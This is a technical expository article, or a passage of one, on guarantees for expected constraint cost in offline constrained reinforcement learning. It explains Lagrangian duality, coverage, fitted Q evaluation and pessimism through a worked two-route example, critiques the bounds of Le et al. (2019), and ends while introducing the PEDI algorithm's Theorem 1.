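# Guarantees on expected constraint cost in offline constrained reinforcement learning

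## Learning a policy from logged data under a cost limit

Offline constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that uses a fixed log of past decisions to choose a policy for making sequences of decisions. A policy is a rule that assigns an action (or probabilities over actions) to each situation. It should earn as much reward as possible while keeping an expected cost below a limit that the user sets. In the more familiar online reinforcement learning, a program acts, observes the result and adjusts, often over millions of trials. Offline, the program learns only from the log. A hospital with treatment records or a car maker with driving logs would not want to run a half-trained policy on patients or in traffic to find out how often it does harm. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) names driving, healthcare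 and robotics as fields where logs exist and experiments are risky or expensive.

People often know what failure rate they would accept without knowing how much reward one failure is worth. A limit on cost lets them specify that rate directly, whereas folding the cost into the reward and using ordinary reinforcement learning would require them to choose an exchange rate between the two. Copying past behaviour may not satisfy the limit, because the log may come from policies that broke it, as Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) point out in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*. The question is therefore what anyone can prove about the cost of a new policy before it has run.

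### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, and the usual reference for it is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, a book that first appeared in 1999. A distribution ρ fixes where an episode starts. At each step t the policy π picks an action a_t in the current state s_t. The environment pays a reward r(s_t, a_t), charges a cost c(s_t, a_t) and moves to a next state s' with probability P(s' | s_t, a_t). A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, gives later steps less weight. Two numbers then summarise a policy, its expected cumulative reward and its expected cumulative cost:

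J_r(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

J_c(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ]

The problem is to maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ τ, where τ is the cost limit. With several costs, each has its own limit. Papers write these constraints with different signs and scales. For example, Ko and colleagues require (1−γ)J_u(π) ≥ θ for an auxiliary reward u between 0 and 1. Setting c = 1 − u gives the equivalent constraint J_c(π) ≤ (1−θ)/(1−γ).

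J_c is an average over episodes, so a policy can meet a limit on J_c and still exceed that limit in some episodes. If the limit is 0.01, a policy that has a cost of 0 in 99 out of 100 episodes and a cost of 1 in the other meets it, and so does a policy that has a cost of exactly 0.01 in every episode. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) treats expectation constraints separately from chance constraints, which cap the probability of a bad outcome, and from almost-sure constraints, which must hold in every episode that can occur. Of the two example policies, only the second would meet an almost-sure limit of 0.01.

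A second description of a policy makes the mathematics much easier. The occupancy measure is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state-action pair:

d^π(s, a) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

These shares add up to 1, and J_c(π) equals the sum of d^π(s, a) c(s, a) over all pairs, divided by 1−γ. Expected reward has the same form, so both are linear in the occupancy measure, even if they depend on the policy's parameters in a complicated way. A nonnegative d is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when it satisfies one linear flow equation per state. Each equation requires the share of time in a state to equal the share that starts there plus the discounted share that arrives through transitions. The constrained problem is therefore a linear program. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) also gives the short proof that memory does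 not help. For any policy, even one that uses the whole history, there is a policy that uses only the current state and has the same occupancy measure. Its probability of taking action a in state s is d^π(s, a) divided by the total share of state s.

If P were known and the number of states modest, a linear-programming solver would finish the job. Offline, P is unknown.

### Two routes

A small example illustrates most of what is peculiar about the constrained problem. In each episode, a delivery vehicle chooses once between a safe route and a short route. The safe route earns 0.6 and fails with probability 0.002. The short route earns 1 and fails with probability 0.05. A failure has a cost of 1 and any other outcome has a cost of 0, so J_c is the probability of failure. The limit on J_c is τ = 0.01.

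There are two deterministic policies. Always taking the short route fails five times as often as the limit allows. Always taking the safe route is fine, but it earns only 0.6 and uses a fifth of the permitted risk. Now let the vehicle take the short route with probability p. Then

J_r = 0.6 + 0.4p and J_c = 0.002 + 0.048p.

The policy meets the limit when p ≤ 0.008/0.048 = 1/6. At p = 1/6 the expected cost is exactly 0.01 and the expected reward is 0.667, about 11% more than the best deterministic policy earns. The optimal policy has to randomise because the limit is strictly between the costs of the two pure choices, so only a mixture can have an expected cost equal to the limit.

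The same is true of larger problems. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, proved that with M constraints some optimal stationary policy needs at most M more actions than a policy without randomisation. With one constraint and finitely many states, that policy has to randomise between two actions in at most one state. Szepesvári notes that banning randomisation can still reduce the value achieved by as much as the whole difference between the best policy and the worst. He also notes that merely checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no fast general method is likely to exist. He concedes, though, that it is hard to persuade people to accept randomisation where they have to account for each decision. This is understandable, since one trip in six in the earlier example takes a route that nobody would approve on its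 own.

### The price of a violation

Most algorithms for the constrained problem start from the Lagrangian, which replaces the limit by a price λ ≥ 0 per unit of violation:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − τ)

The minimum of L over λ ≥ 0 is J_r(π) if the policy π is within the cost limit, and minus infinity if it exceeds the limit, because λ can grow without bound. Maximising this minimum over policies is therefore the same as solving the original problem. Swapping the order, so that λ is fixed first, is useful because the best policy for a fixed λ solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc, for which there are many methods. Strong duality means that the swap does not change the optimal value.

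On the two routes,

L = 0.6 + 0.008λ + p(0.4 − 0.048λ).

When λ is below 0.4/0.048, about 8.3, the vehicle does best by always taking the short route, and L is 1 − 0.04λ. Above that value, it does best by always taking the safe route, and L is 0.6 + 0.008λ. The two lines cross at λ ≈ 8.3, where L is 0.667. This is the dual value, and it equals the constrained optimum. Strong duality holds here only because the vehicle can mix the two routes. With deterministic policies alone, the constrained optimum would be 0.6 and the dual value would still be 0.667.

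At the crossing point, λ = 8.3, the term in p vanishes and L = 0.667 for every p from 0 to 1. A solver given the right multiplier can therefore return "always short", which violates the limit by 0.04. Szepesvári calls the idea that the right multiplier reduces the problem to an ordinary one "seriously flawed", and compares it with rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy does equally well against an opponent who plays uniformly at random, but only the uniform strategy is safe if the opponent can adjust. The solver needs to find a saddle point, which is a policy and a multiplier where neither can be improved while the other is held fixed.

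Primal-dual methods alternate between updating the policy in response to the current multiplier λ and changing λ in proportion to J_c(π) − τ. In the two-route example, a round of "always short" raises λ by 0.04 times the step size, and a round of "always safe" lowers it by 0.008 times the step size. For λ to stay near 8.3, there must be five safe rounds for every short one. Averaging the policies from all the rounds gives the right policy, which no single round produces. These algorithms therefore often return a mixture policy, which picks one of the earlier policies at random at the start of an episode and follows it throughout.

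Strong duality usually comes with a further assumption, Slater's condition, that some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare. The amount of room is the Slater margin φ. On the two routes the safe route provides it: φ = 0.01 − 0.002 = 0.008. Its main use is to put a ceiling on the multiplier. If π_S is the policy with room to spare, strong duality gives

J_r(π*) ≥ L(π_S, λ*) ≥ J_r(π_S) + λ*φ,

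so the optimal multiplier λ* is at most (J_r(π*) − J_r(π_S))/φ. On the two routes that is 0.0667/0.008, again 8.3, so the ceiling is exact.

If the limit is lowered to 0.002, the margin disappears. Every λ from 8.3 upwards is then optimal, so an algorithm may keep raising λ indefinitely. Worse, if the learner estimates the safe route's failure rate at 0.0021, the estimated problem has no solution. In a finite problem with known probabilities, the primal and dual optimal values are still equal, since linear programs have no duality gap once some policy is feasible. The margin matters more outside that case, because without it there may be no finite multiplier that attains the optimal value. For example, if we maximise x subject to x² ≤ 0, the only feasible point is 0, but the Lagrangian x − λx² has maximum 1/(4λ), which is above 0 for every λ > 0. For constrained processes with countably many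 states, Altman proved that there is no duality gap under additional conditions on the process. Le and colleagues get strong duality by assuming Slater's condition and allowing mixtures of policies, and remark that where the condition fails one can raise τ by a tiny amount.

### What the log covers

The learner has a dataset D of n records, each with a state, an action, the reward and cost that followed, and the next state. Most proofs assume that the state-action pairs are drawn independently from a data distribution μ. Real logs consist of whole episodes whose steps depend on one another, and Ko and colleagues say they assume independence to make the statistics tractable.

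How much we can learn about a policy π from the log depends on how well the log covers the state-action pairs π visits. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) measures this coverage by the concentrability coefficient C^π, the smallest number such that d^π(s, a) ≤ C^π μ(s, a) for every pair, where d^π and μ are the distributions of pairs under π and in the log. C^π is 1 if the log comes from π itself, and infinite if π visits even one pair that has zero probability under μ.

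Suppose the vehicle's log holds 1,000 trips, 950 by the safe route and 50 by the short one, with μ in the same proportions. The best policy takes the short route a sixth of the time, so its coefficient is (1/6)/0.05, about 3.3. The coefficient for "always short" is 1/0.05 = 20. Full coverage requires a bound on the coefficient of every policy that the algorithm might consider, so the bound here must be at least 20. Partial coverage requires a bound for only one good policy, so 3.3 is enough. The difference is mild with two routes, but in a problem with thousands of states a log can easily cover one sensible policy and miss most of the others entirely, in which case a theorem that assumes full coverage does not apply.

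### The form of the guarantee

Write π̂ for the policy that an algorithm returns. The results in this field nearly all take the following form: with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the dataset,

J_c(π̂) ≤ τ + ε.

A companion bound guarantees that J_r(π̂) is close to the reward of the best feasible policy. Without it, a learner could satisfy the constraint guarantee by always choosing a safe action, however little reward that earned. The slack ε depends on n, on coverage and on how well the learner's function class fits the problem. Its statistical part typically shrinks like 1/√n, so halving that part takes four times as much data.

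The guarantee involves two kinds of chance. The first is in the log, and in the algorithm if it is randomised. A different set of 1,000 trips would have led to a different π̂, and the confidence parameter δ is the share of such logs for which the bound fails. Once π̂ has been learned, J_c(π̂) is a fixed but unknown number. It is an average over the second kind of chance, which comes from the starting states, transitions and policy's random choices in future episodes. If the bound holds with τ + ε = 0.01, the vehicle may still fail on up to one trip in a hundred on average.

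The log of 1,000 trips shows how δ arises. The chance that 50 trips by the short route include no failure is 0.95^50, or about 7.7%. A learner that uses the observed frequencies as its estimates would then estimate the short route's risk as zero and always take it, with a true J_c of 0.05. Another 20% of logs contain exactly one failure among the 50, which makes the estimate 0.02. If the safe route's estimate is correct, the learner then takes the short route 44% of the time, for a true cost of 0.023. For this learner and this log, no theorem could guarantee a slack below 0.04 with δ below 7.7%.

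### Estimating a cost without running the policy

If we could collect new episodes, we could estimate J_c by running π̂ ten thousand times and averaging the cost. Without them, we have to estimate J_c from the log, which is called off-policy evaluation. In ordinary supervised learning, as Le and colleagues observe, one can check a constraint on a classifier by running it on the training data. The same check doesn't work for π̂, because its cost depends on the states its own actions lead to, and the log records only what followed another policy's actions.

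The most direct method reweights logged episodes by how much more likely they are under the new policy than under the old one. It is unbiased, but the weights can become so large that the estimate has high variance. If the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability and the new one always takes the first, only about one in a million logged 20-step episodes matches the new policy, and each match gets a weight of about a million. Regression methods fit a model of future cost, which reduces the variance but introduces bias wherever the model is wrong. Doubly robust methods combine reweighting with regression.

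As Ko and colleagues stress, constraints make this harder than it is for reward alone, because a primal-dual method needs a cost estimate in every round to update the multiplier λ. The data may cover the intermediate policies far worse than the final one. In the two-route example, every short round requires an estimate of the cost of "always short", which has a coverage coefficient of 20, although the final mixture's is 3.3. Underestimating that cost keeps λ too low, which leads to more short rounds.

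Pessimism, the usual remedy for sparse data, means estimating rewards low and costs high, by a margin that grows where there are fewer records. It comes from offline learning without constraints. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) attribute much of the loss in reward to spurious correlation: a learner picks whatever has the highest estimate, and an action with only a handful of records is especially likely to have an estimate far above its true value. Their algorithm subtracts from each estimated value a quantity Γ that, with high probability, exceeds the estimation error at every state, action and step at once. They prove that the resulting loss of reward is at most twice the expected sum of Γ along the path of the optimal policy, so poorly covered actions off that path do not increase the bound. Rashidinejad and colleagues give an example with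 slot machines, in which one arm always pays 1/2 and the others pay 1 with probability 1/4. Even if nearly all the data come from the good arm, a bad arm with one pull and one lucky payout has the best average. They show that picking the arm with the best average can lose a constant amount however large the log is, whereas picking the arm with the highest lower confidence bound loses at most on the order of √(C*/n), up to logarithms, where C* is the coefficient of the optimal policy. For a cost, the learner adds the margin instead, so in the two-route example it estimates a higher risk for the short route than its 50 trips show.

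## Batch policy learning under constraints (2019)

Le and colleagues knew of no earlier work on constrained policy learning from a fixed log when they published their algorithm in 2019. They built it from regression methods for unconstrained problems. It uses the regression estimates of reward and cost without any pessimistic adjustment, so their guarantee has to assume full coverage.

### One round of the algorithm

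The algorithm searches for a saddle point of the Lagrangian. Each of the m costs has its own limit and multiplier. The user picks a step size η, a tolerance ω and a ceiling B on the sum of these multipliers. A dummy constraint, whose cost and limit are both zero, has a multiplier equal to B minus that sum, so the m+1 multipliers always add up to B. They all start at B/(m+1).

Each round begins by looking for the best policy under the current multipliers, which is the best policy for the reward r − λ·c, where λ·c is the sum of the costs weighted by their multipliers. The algorithm finds it by fitted Q iteration, an older method that turns reinforcement learning into a series of regressions. It starts from any function Q_0 of states and actions in a chosen class F. In the k-th regression, record i gets the target

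y_i = r_i − λ·c_i + γ max_a Q_{k−1}(s'_i, a)

and Q_k is the function in F that predicts these targets from (s_i, a_i) with the smallest mean squared error. After K regressions, the policy π_t takes the action with the highest Q_K in each state.

Next the algorithm needs to know what π_t would earn and cost. For this Le and colleagues introduced fitted Q evaluation, which runs the same series of regressions with the policy's own action in place of the best one:

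y_i = c_i + γ Q_{k−1}(s'_i, π(s'_i))

The previous regression predicts the cost of taking π's action in state s'_i, so the log doesn't have to contain an example of that action in that state. If Q_0 is zero, Q_1 predicts the cost of one step, Q_2 the discounted cost of two steps, and so on. Averaging Q_K(s, π(s)) over starting states gives the estimate Ĵ_c(π). The algorithm does this once for the reward and once for each cost.

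The algorithm then forms the mixture policy π̂, which gives equal probability to every policy found so far, and averages all the multipliers so far to get λ̂. It stops and returns π̂ when two estimated values of the Lagrangian differ by at most ω. The first is the value of the best reply to λ̂, which takes another run of fitted Q iteration to find. The second is the value of π̂ when all of B is on the constraint that π̂ violates most, or on the dummy if π̂ violates none. The two values are equal at an exact saddle point.

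Otherwise it updates the multipliers by a rule called exponentiated gradient, which multiplies each one by a factor and rescales them so that they still add up to B:

λ_i ← B λ_i e^{ηz_i} / Σ_j λ_j e^{ηz_j}, where z_i = Ĵ_{c_i}(π_t) − τ_i

and z is 0 for the dummy. A violated limit has a positive z, so its multiplier grows.

### A minus sign in the printed update

Le and colleagues print this update with e^{−ηz_i}. With the minus sign, violating a limit lowers the penalty on further violations. In the example of the delivery vehicle with two routes, with B = 30, the multiplier λ starts at 15. This is above 8.3, so the vehicle takes the safe route and z is −0.008. The printed formula then raises λ, and the vehicle takes the safe route in every later round too. If λ had started below 8.3, it would have fallen towards 0, and the vehicle would always have taken the short route. The stopping test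 would at least prevent the algorithm from returning either policy, since the gap would settle near 0.24 for the safe route and 1.2 for the short one.

The convergence proof in Appendix B needs the plus sign because it relies on a bound for an update that raises the multipliers of violated limits. Le and colleagues kept the minus sign in the version they published at ICML in 2019, and it also appears in an appendix to the preprint, in a variant with ordinary gradient steps. The minus sign is almost certainly a misprint, because the gap shrank in their experiments.

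With the plus sign, the algorithm works correctly. For B = 30 and η = 50, the values in Le and colleagues' smaller experiment, λ falls from 15 to 12.0, 9.3 and 6.9. At 6.9 the vehicle takes the short route, which raises λ to 20.7, and five safe rounds bring it back to 6.9. The mixture therefore approaches the optimum of one short trip in six.

How many rounds does this take? Theorem 4.1 bounds the gap after T rounds by

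2B log(m+1)/(ηT) + 2ηBḠ²

where Ḡ is an upper bound on any policy's cumulative cost. A small η slows the multipliers' progress away from their starting values, and a large η makes them swing too far. The best compromise, η = ω/(4Ḡ²B), brings the gap down to ω after 16B²Ḡ² log(m+1)/ω² rounds. For one constraint with B = 30, Ḡ = 1 and ω = 0.01, that is about 100 million rounds, and each round trains several regression models. The step size of 50 in the experiment was 600,000 times larger than the theorem's choice. The theorem proves that the algorithm stops, but it doesn't explain why it stopped quickly in practice. Exponentiated gradient does have an advantage when there are many constraints, since its regret bound grows with √log m, against √m for ordinary gradient steps.

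### The error of fitted Q evaluation

The rest of the guarantee depends on how far Ĵ_c(π) can be from J_c(π). Theorem 4.2 bounds the difference, with probability at least 1−δ, by

|Ĵ_c(π) − J_c(π)| ≤ √γ/(1−γ)^{3/2} · [ √β (2d + ε_fit) + 2γ^{K/2} Ḡ/√(1−γ) ]

provided that n is at least of the order of

(Ḡ⁴/ε_fit²) · (log(K/δ) + dim_F log(Ḡ²/ε_fit²) + log dim_F).

Here ε_fit is the root-mean-square statistical error of a single regression over the data distribution μ. The pseudo-dimension dim_F measures how flexible the function class is. For common neural networks with W weights in L layers, it is at most on the order of W·L·log W. The required n grows like 1/ε_fit², whereas it grew like 1/ε_fit⁴ in earlier analyses of similar methods with nonlinear functions.

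The proof tracks how errors carry over from one regression to the next. The mean of the target y given (s, a) is the one-step backup of Q_{k−1}, which is the immediate cost plus γ times the expected value of Q_{k−1} at the next state. Q_k differs from this backup by an error e_k, and it also inherits the error of Q_{k−1} multiplied by γ. Over K regressions, the total error is therefore a discounted sum of the e_k, plus γ^K times the error of the starting guess Q_0. The last term of the bound comes from Q_0 and can easily be made small by running more regressions. The factor in front is a bigger problem, since it is 87 for γ = 0.95 and about 1,000 for γ = 0.99.

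The coefficient β appears because each regression is accurate on average over μ, while the policy π may spend its time elsewhere. For each number of steps m, let β(m) be the largest ratio between the probability of reaching a state-action pair after m steps and that pair's probability under μ. The maximum runs over all pairs and over all ways of switching from one policy to another at every step. Then

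β = (1−γ)² Σ_{m≥1} m γ^{m−1} β(m),

and since the weights add up to 1, β is a weighted average of these worst-case ratios. The concentrability coefficient C^π, in contrast, concerns one policy followed throughout. Le and colleagues note that evaluating a single policy requires less than a finite β. Fitted Q iteration does need the switching, because every Q_k has its own greedy policy and the proof has to chain them together. A finite β is therefore a strong form of full coverage.

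"Batch policy learning under constraints" notes that β is at most LM if no policy can make any state more than L times as likely as it is in the log, and the logging policy takes every action with probability above 1/M in every state. The paper also states that β is finite in every finite problem, but this is true only if the log gives positive probability to every state-action pair that some policy can reach.

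The remaining term, d, measures how far the backup of a function in the class F can be from F. (The main text defines it under π's distribution, whereas the proof uses μ.) It doesn't shrink with n, and in general nobody can estimate it from data. For their main guarantee, Le and colleagues assume that d is zero, which is Bellman completeness. They argue that a rich enough class makes d small, but enlarging a class can also increase d. The class that contains only the true cost function of π is complete for π, because that function is its own backup. If we add one wrong function, the class stays complete only if it also contains that function's backup, the backup of that backup, and so on.

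### What Theorem 4.4 guarantees

Write C̄ for the bound on a policy's cumulative reward in absolute value, and V̄ = C̄ + BḠ for the largest value that the Lagrangian's combined reward r − λ·c can accumulate. (In their main text Le and colleagues define C̄ and Ḡ as bounds on a single step, but the proofs use them as bounds on cumulative values.) Suppose that β is finite, that F is complete, and that n satisfies the condition above with V̄ in place of Ḡ and K(m+1) in place of K. Then, with probability at least 1−δ, every cost satisfies

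J_c(π̂) ≤ τ + 2(V̄+ω)/B + √γ/(1−γ)^{3/2} · [ √β ε_fit + 2γ^{K/2} V̄/√(1−γ) ]

and the reward satisfies

J_r(π̂) ≥ J_r(π*) − ω − (4+B)γ/(1−γ)³ · [ √β ε_fit + 2γ^{K/2} V̄ ].

The last part of the cost bound is the error of fitted Q evaluation. The middle part, 2(V̄+ω)/B, is supposed to vanish as B grows, and Le and colleagues write that a sufficiently large B makes each constraint approximately satisfied. But V̄ itself contains BḠ, so

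2(V̄+ω)/B = 2Ḡ + 2(C̄+ω)/B,

which tends to 2Ḡ. Since no policy's cost can exceed Ḡ in the first place, the printed bound is true of every policy, including the worst one.

The proof supports a much better bound. Let v be the largest violation of π̂ according to the estimates, and let π be any policy that meets all the limits according to the estimates. With all of B on the worst violation, π̂ has a Lagrangian value of Ĵ_r(π̂) − Bv. The best reply to λ̂ has a value of at least Ĵ_r(π), since π pays no penalty. The algorithm stops only when these values are within ω of each other, so

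Bv ≤ Ĵ_r(π̂) − Ĵ_r(π) + ω.

A violation of v incurs a penalty of Bv, which cannot exceed the extra reward the violation brings plus the tolerance ω. Two rewards differ by at most 2C̄, so v is at most (2C̄+ω)/B. Lemma C.2 in the preprint's Appendix C gives the bound 2(C̄+ω)/B by a slightly longer argument, and this bound goes to zero as B grows. The appendix's final step then replaces C̄ with the larger V̄, which is valid but loses the convergence to zero. The conference version also has V̄ in the theorem. The middle term of the cost bound should be 2(C̄+ω)/B.

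Even the corrected term is loose. On the two routes, with B = 30 and ω = 0.01, it allows a violation of 0.067, nearly seven times the limit. The bound that Le and colleagues prove does not use the size of the Slater margin, which would give a tighter result. Suppose the estimated problem has an optimal multiplier λ*, which the margin keeps finite. By strong duality, a policy that violates the limit by v can earn at most λ*v more than the best feasible policy. The inequality above then becomes (B − λ*)v ≤ ω. On the two routes λ* is 8.3, so v is at most 0.01/21.7, or about 0.0005.

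Without the margin, the only way to reduce the violation term is to raise B, which requires much more data. Fitted Q iteration has to fit a combined reward whose cumulative value can be as large as V̄, and the required n grows like V̄⁴. If C̄ = Ḡ = 1, getting the term down to 0.001 requires B ≈ 2,000, which for the same ε_fit takes over 17 million times as much data as B = 30. Evaluating a single cost involves values only up to Ḡ, but the theorem uses the same n for evaluating costs and fitting the combined reward. Raising B has a second effect on the reward bound, because the Lagrangian multiplies an error in a cost estimate by up to B. To keep that bound fixed, ε_fit has to shrink like 1/B, so n has to grow roughly like B⁶.

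The appendix gives the theorem's constants. With γ = 0.95, β = 10, B = 30 and C̄ = Ḡ = 1, ε_fit must be below about 0.000036 for the regression error to add at most 0.01 to the cost bound. The theorem then requires n to be above 24 · 214 · 31⁴/ε_fit², which is about 4 × 10^18 before the logarithmic factors. This much data is sufficient in the worst case, and actual learning may need far less, but the requirement is too large for the theorem to be a practical way to certify a policy for a real system.

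The proof also has some gaps, though none changes the form of the result. Lemma C.2 assumes that some policy's estimated costs meet the limits, which is safe only if the Slater margin exceeds the estimation error. It also treats the best reply to λ̂ as exact, although fitted Q iteration finds only an approximate one; correcting this adds the error of fitted Q iteration, divided by B, to the violation. The bound for the mixture needs accurate cost estimates for all T policies at once, and a union bound over them adds a log T to the data requirement. The most serious gap is that the analysis treats Q_{k−1} as fixed when it bounds the error of Q_k, even though both come from the same records. The usual repairs, both of which increase n, are to use fresh data for each regression or to prove a bound that holds for every target the function class can produce.

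### The combination lock

Le and colleagues use the combination lock example to show what happens when β is very large. N states form a chain, and each episode starts in state 1. Action R moves one state forward, and action L returns to state 1. Only state N has a nonzero reward. A policy that always takes R reaches state N in N−1 steps. But if the logging policy takes L with probability at least ν in every state, N−1 moves from state 1 reach state N with probability at most (1−ν)^{N−1}.

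With 21 states and an even chance of L and R, the probability of reaching state 21 in 20 steps is about one in a million. The policy "always R" is certain to be there after 20 steps, so β(20) is at least around a million. The number of episodes needed by both fitted Q iteration and fitted Q evaluation then grows exponentially with N.

The example is more worrying for a constraint, where state 21 has a cost instead of a reward. A log of 100,000 attempts has about a 91% chance of containing no visit to that state. Without a visit, the log provides no evidence of the cost for any regression to use, and if the fitted function predicts zero where it has no data, "always R" passes any limit. A large number of records doesn't rule this out, because a log could contain millions of transitions between the first few states and none that reach state 21.

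### The experiments of 2019

Le and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simulated tasks that were standard at the time. One of them, FrozenLake, is an 8×8 grid with a start, a goal and several holes, where an episode ends at the goal or in a hole. The log had 5,000 trajectories from a suboptimal policy. Stepping into a hole had a cost of 1, so the expected cost was the probability of falling into a hole. They set the limit at 0.1, about 75% of the logging policy's cost. The gap between the two Lagrangian values fell quickly, and the learned policy met the limit throughout. It also matched the reward of an online learner that ignored the constraint.

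That last result suggests that the constraint was not very demanding. An episode that ends in a hole never reaches the goal, so maximising the chance of reaching the goal already favours avoiding holes. It is also unclear how well the log covered the grid. The main text describes the logging policy as a shortest-path policy with some random moves added, but the appendix describes it as moving at random 95% of the time and following a trained network otherwise. Moving at random that often would probably lead to far more falls into holes than the stated cost of about 0.13 implies, so the appendix may have swapped the two probabilities. This affects the guarantee because, if random moves are uniform over the four actions, the constant M in the sufficient condition is about 4 when 95% of moves are random and up to 80 when 5% are.

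In CarRacing, the constraints conflicted with the reward. The program received 96×96 colour images and chose among 12 combinations of steering, gas and brake. It earned a reward for each new tile of track and a small penalty at every step. One cost counted braking actions, and the other measured distance from the centre of the lane. Le and colleagues set each limit at 75% of the value for an online learner trained without constraints. Randomised runs of that learner also produced the dataset of about 94,000 transitions. The preprint reports about 1,500 trajectories, while the conference version reports about 5,000 for the same number of transitions.

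The mixture violated the braking limit in several early rounds, then met both limits with a reward comparable to the unconstrained learner's. Le and colleagues also trained policies with fixed multipliers over a grid of values, and only about 10% of these met both limits. No policy from least-squares policy iteration, an older method with linear functions, met both. Small changes in the multipliers could change whether a policy met a limit, as happens at λ = 8.3 on the two routes.

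"Batch policy learning under constraints" suggests that a user who doesn't want a randomised policy can pick the single component with the best estimates. This would have been reasonable in CarRacing, where the individual policies nearly always met the limits. However, the theorem doesn't cover a component chosen this way. In the two-route example, one component always takes the short route, and choosing the best estimate out of many favours policies whose costs happen to be underestimated.

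The paper's comparison of evaluation methods has probably held up best. Le and colleagues estimated the constraint cost of one policy per task from random subsets containing 10% to 100% of the logged transitions, with 30 trials for each size. Fitted Q evaluation did about as well as two doubly robust methods on FrozenLake and clearly better than every alternative on CarRacing. Logged CarRacing episodes ran to as many as 469 steps, and both the policy and the environment were deterministic. Hardly any logged episode matched the new policy's choices, so reweighting typically gave an estimate of exactly 0. This error is especially serious for a safety cost, because a policy with an estimated cost of 0 appears to meet every limit.

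The doubly robust methods had a different problem because they needed a model of the environment, and the neural network Le and colleagues trained as that model could not predict states more than a few steps ahead. A better model might have narrowed the difference, and they called for a more thorough benchmark of evaluation methods on problems of this size.

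## Pessimistic dual iteration (2021)

Fitted Q evaluation can estimate a cost of zero for a policy because the log has no records from the states where that policy does harm. *Offline Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via Pessimistic Dual Value Iteration* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Pessimistic Dual Iteration (PEDI), an algorithm that assigns high costs wherever records are few. PEDI extends the pessimistic value iteration of Jin and colleagues to problems with constraints, and its guarantee requires no assumption about how well the log covers any policy.

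### From many objectives to one reward and one cost

Wu and colleagues treat a broader problem than usual. Each step has D costs between 0 and 1, and a convex preference function combines their expected totals into one number. The policy should minimize this number while keeping the expected totals in a convex target set. Their example is a home automation system whose users care more about lighting at some times and about climate at others. Episodes last H steps without discounting, so J_r and J_c are plain sums here.

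The usual problem is the case D = 2. The first cost is the lost reward 1 − r, and the preference function returns its expected total, H − J_r(π). The second cost is c, and the target set contains every pair of totals with J_c ≤ τ, so the distance from a policy's totals to this set is its constraint violation.

PEDI replaces the limit by a penalty ν per unit of violation and minimises

J_r(π*) − J_r(π) + ν max(J_c(π) − τ, 0).

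The penalty term equals the maximum of λ(J_c(π) − τ) over λ between 0 and ν, so the penalized objective is again the Lagrangian, with the multiplier capped at ν. Wu and colleagues treat general preference functions and target sets the same way, using convex conjugates to write a curved function as the maximum of many linear ones. For any fixed linear function, an ordinary planning method can find the best policy.

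The cap ν has to be high enough that the penalty for breaking the limit always outweighs the reward gained. The paper's main text gives the condition as ν > 1, but this is too low in the two-route example. With ν = 2, always taking the short route yields 0.333 more reward than the best feasible mixture and incurs a penalty of only 2 × 0.04 = 0.08. A violation of v can raise the reward by up to λ*v, where λ* is the optimal multiplier, so ν has to exceed λ*.

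The theorem uses a safer value, ν = ρ, where ρ is 2 divided by the sine of an angle that measures how sharply the boundary of the target set meets the boundary of the set of achievable totals. With one cost, the angle at the constrained optimum gives ρ = 2√(1+λ*²), or about 17 for the two routes. (The achievable totals there form a line segment, which has a normal on each side. The formula uses the normal that points towards more reward and less cost; the other gives ρ = 2.) Users don't know λ*, but they can replace it with the upper bound given by the Slater margin.

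### Planning with inflated costs

PEDI first uses the log to estimate the transition probabilities P̂ and the costs ĉ. It also computes a margin for each estimate. Wu and colleagues call the margins an uncertainty quantifier if, with probability at least 1−δ,

|P̂_h(s'|s,a) − P_h(s'|s,a)| ≤ Γ^P_h(s,a,s') and |ĉ_h(s,a) − c_h(s,a)| ≤ Γ^c_h(s,a)

for every state, action, next state and step h at once. The lost reward has a margin of its own, Γ^r.

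Planning needs the expected future cost, which is an average of some function V over next states. If V lies between 0 and H, the error in that average is at most

Γ_h(s,a) = H Σ_{s'} Γ^P_h(s,a,s').

The algorithm then works backwards from the last step, with V_{H+1} = 0:

Q_h(s,a) = ĉ_h(s,a) + Σ_{s'} P̂_h(s'|s,a) V_{h+1}(s') + Γ_h(s,a) + Γ^c_h(s,a).

PEDI computes a second table in the same way for the lost reward. In each state, the policy takes the action with the smallest sum of lost reward and λ times cost, and V_h is the table entry for that action. Both tables include the margins, so it underestimates rewards and overestimates costs.

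PEDI truncates each table entry to between 0 and H−h+1, the most that the remaining steps can cost, before using it. Without truncation, a state-action pair with no records could get an estimate far above any possible cost, and the excess would carry over into the estimates for every earlier state from which the policy might reach that pair. Truncation also keeps V below H, as the formula for Γ_h requires.

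Wu and colleagues derive the margins for linear kernel processes, which Hong and Tewari (2024), in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs*, call linear mixture MDPs. In these processes, each transition probability is linear in known features of (s, a, s'), with unknown weights, and the costs are linear in features φ(s,a). The cost margin is κ√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where the matrix Λ grows with each record and κ depends on the number of features and on δ. In a finite problem with one feature per state-action pair, the margin under Jin and colleagues' version of Λ is κ/√(m+1) for a pair with m records.

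After each round of planning, PEDI has a policy π_k and a pessimistic estimate J̄_c(π_k) of its cost. It then updates the multiplier by

λ_{k+1} = λ_k + step × (J̄_c(π_k) − τ),

and moves the result to 0 or ν if it falls outside that range. The difference J̄_c(π_k) − τ is a slope (a subgradient) of the estimated dual function at λ_k, and the step length shrinks like 1/√k. After K rounds the algorithm returns the mixture policy π̂, which follows each π_k with probability 1/K. Every round reuses the same P̂, ĉ and margins, so a round consists of one backward pass and no regressions.

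### The bound in Theorem 1

For one reward and one cost, Theorem 1 states that whenever the margins are valid,

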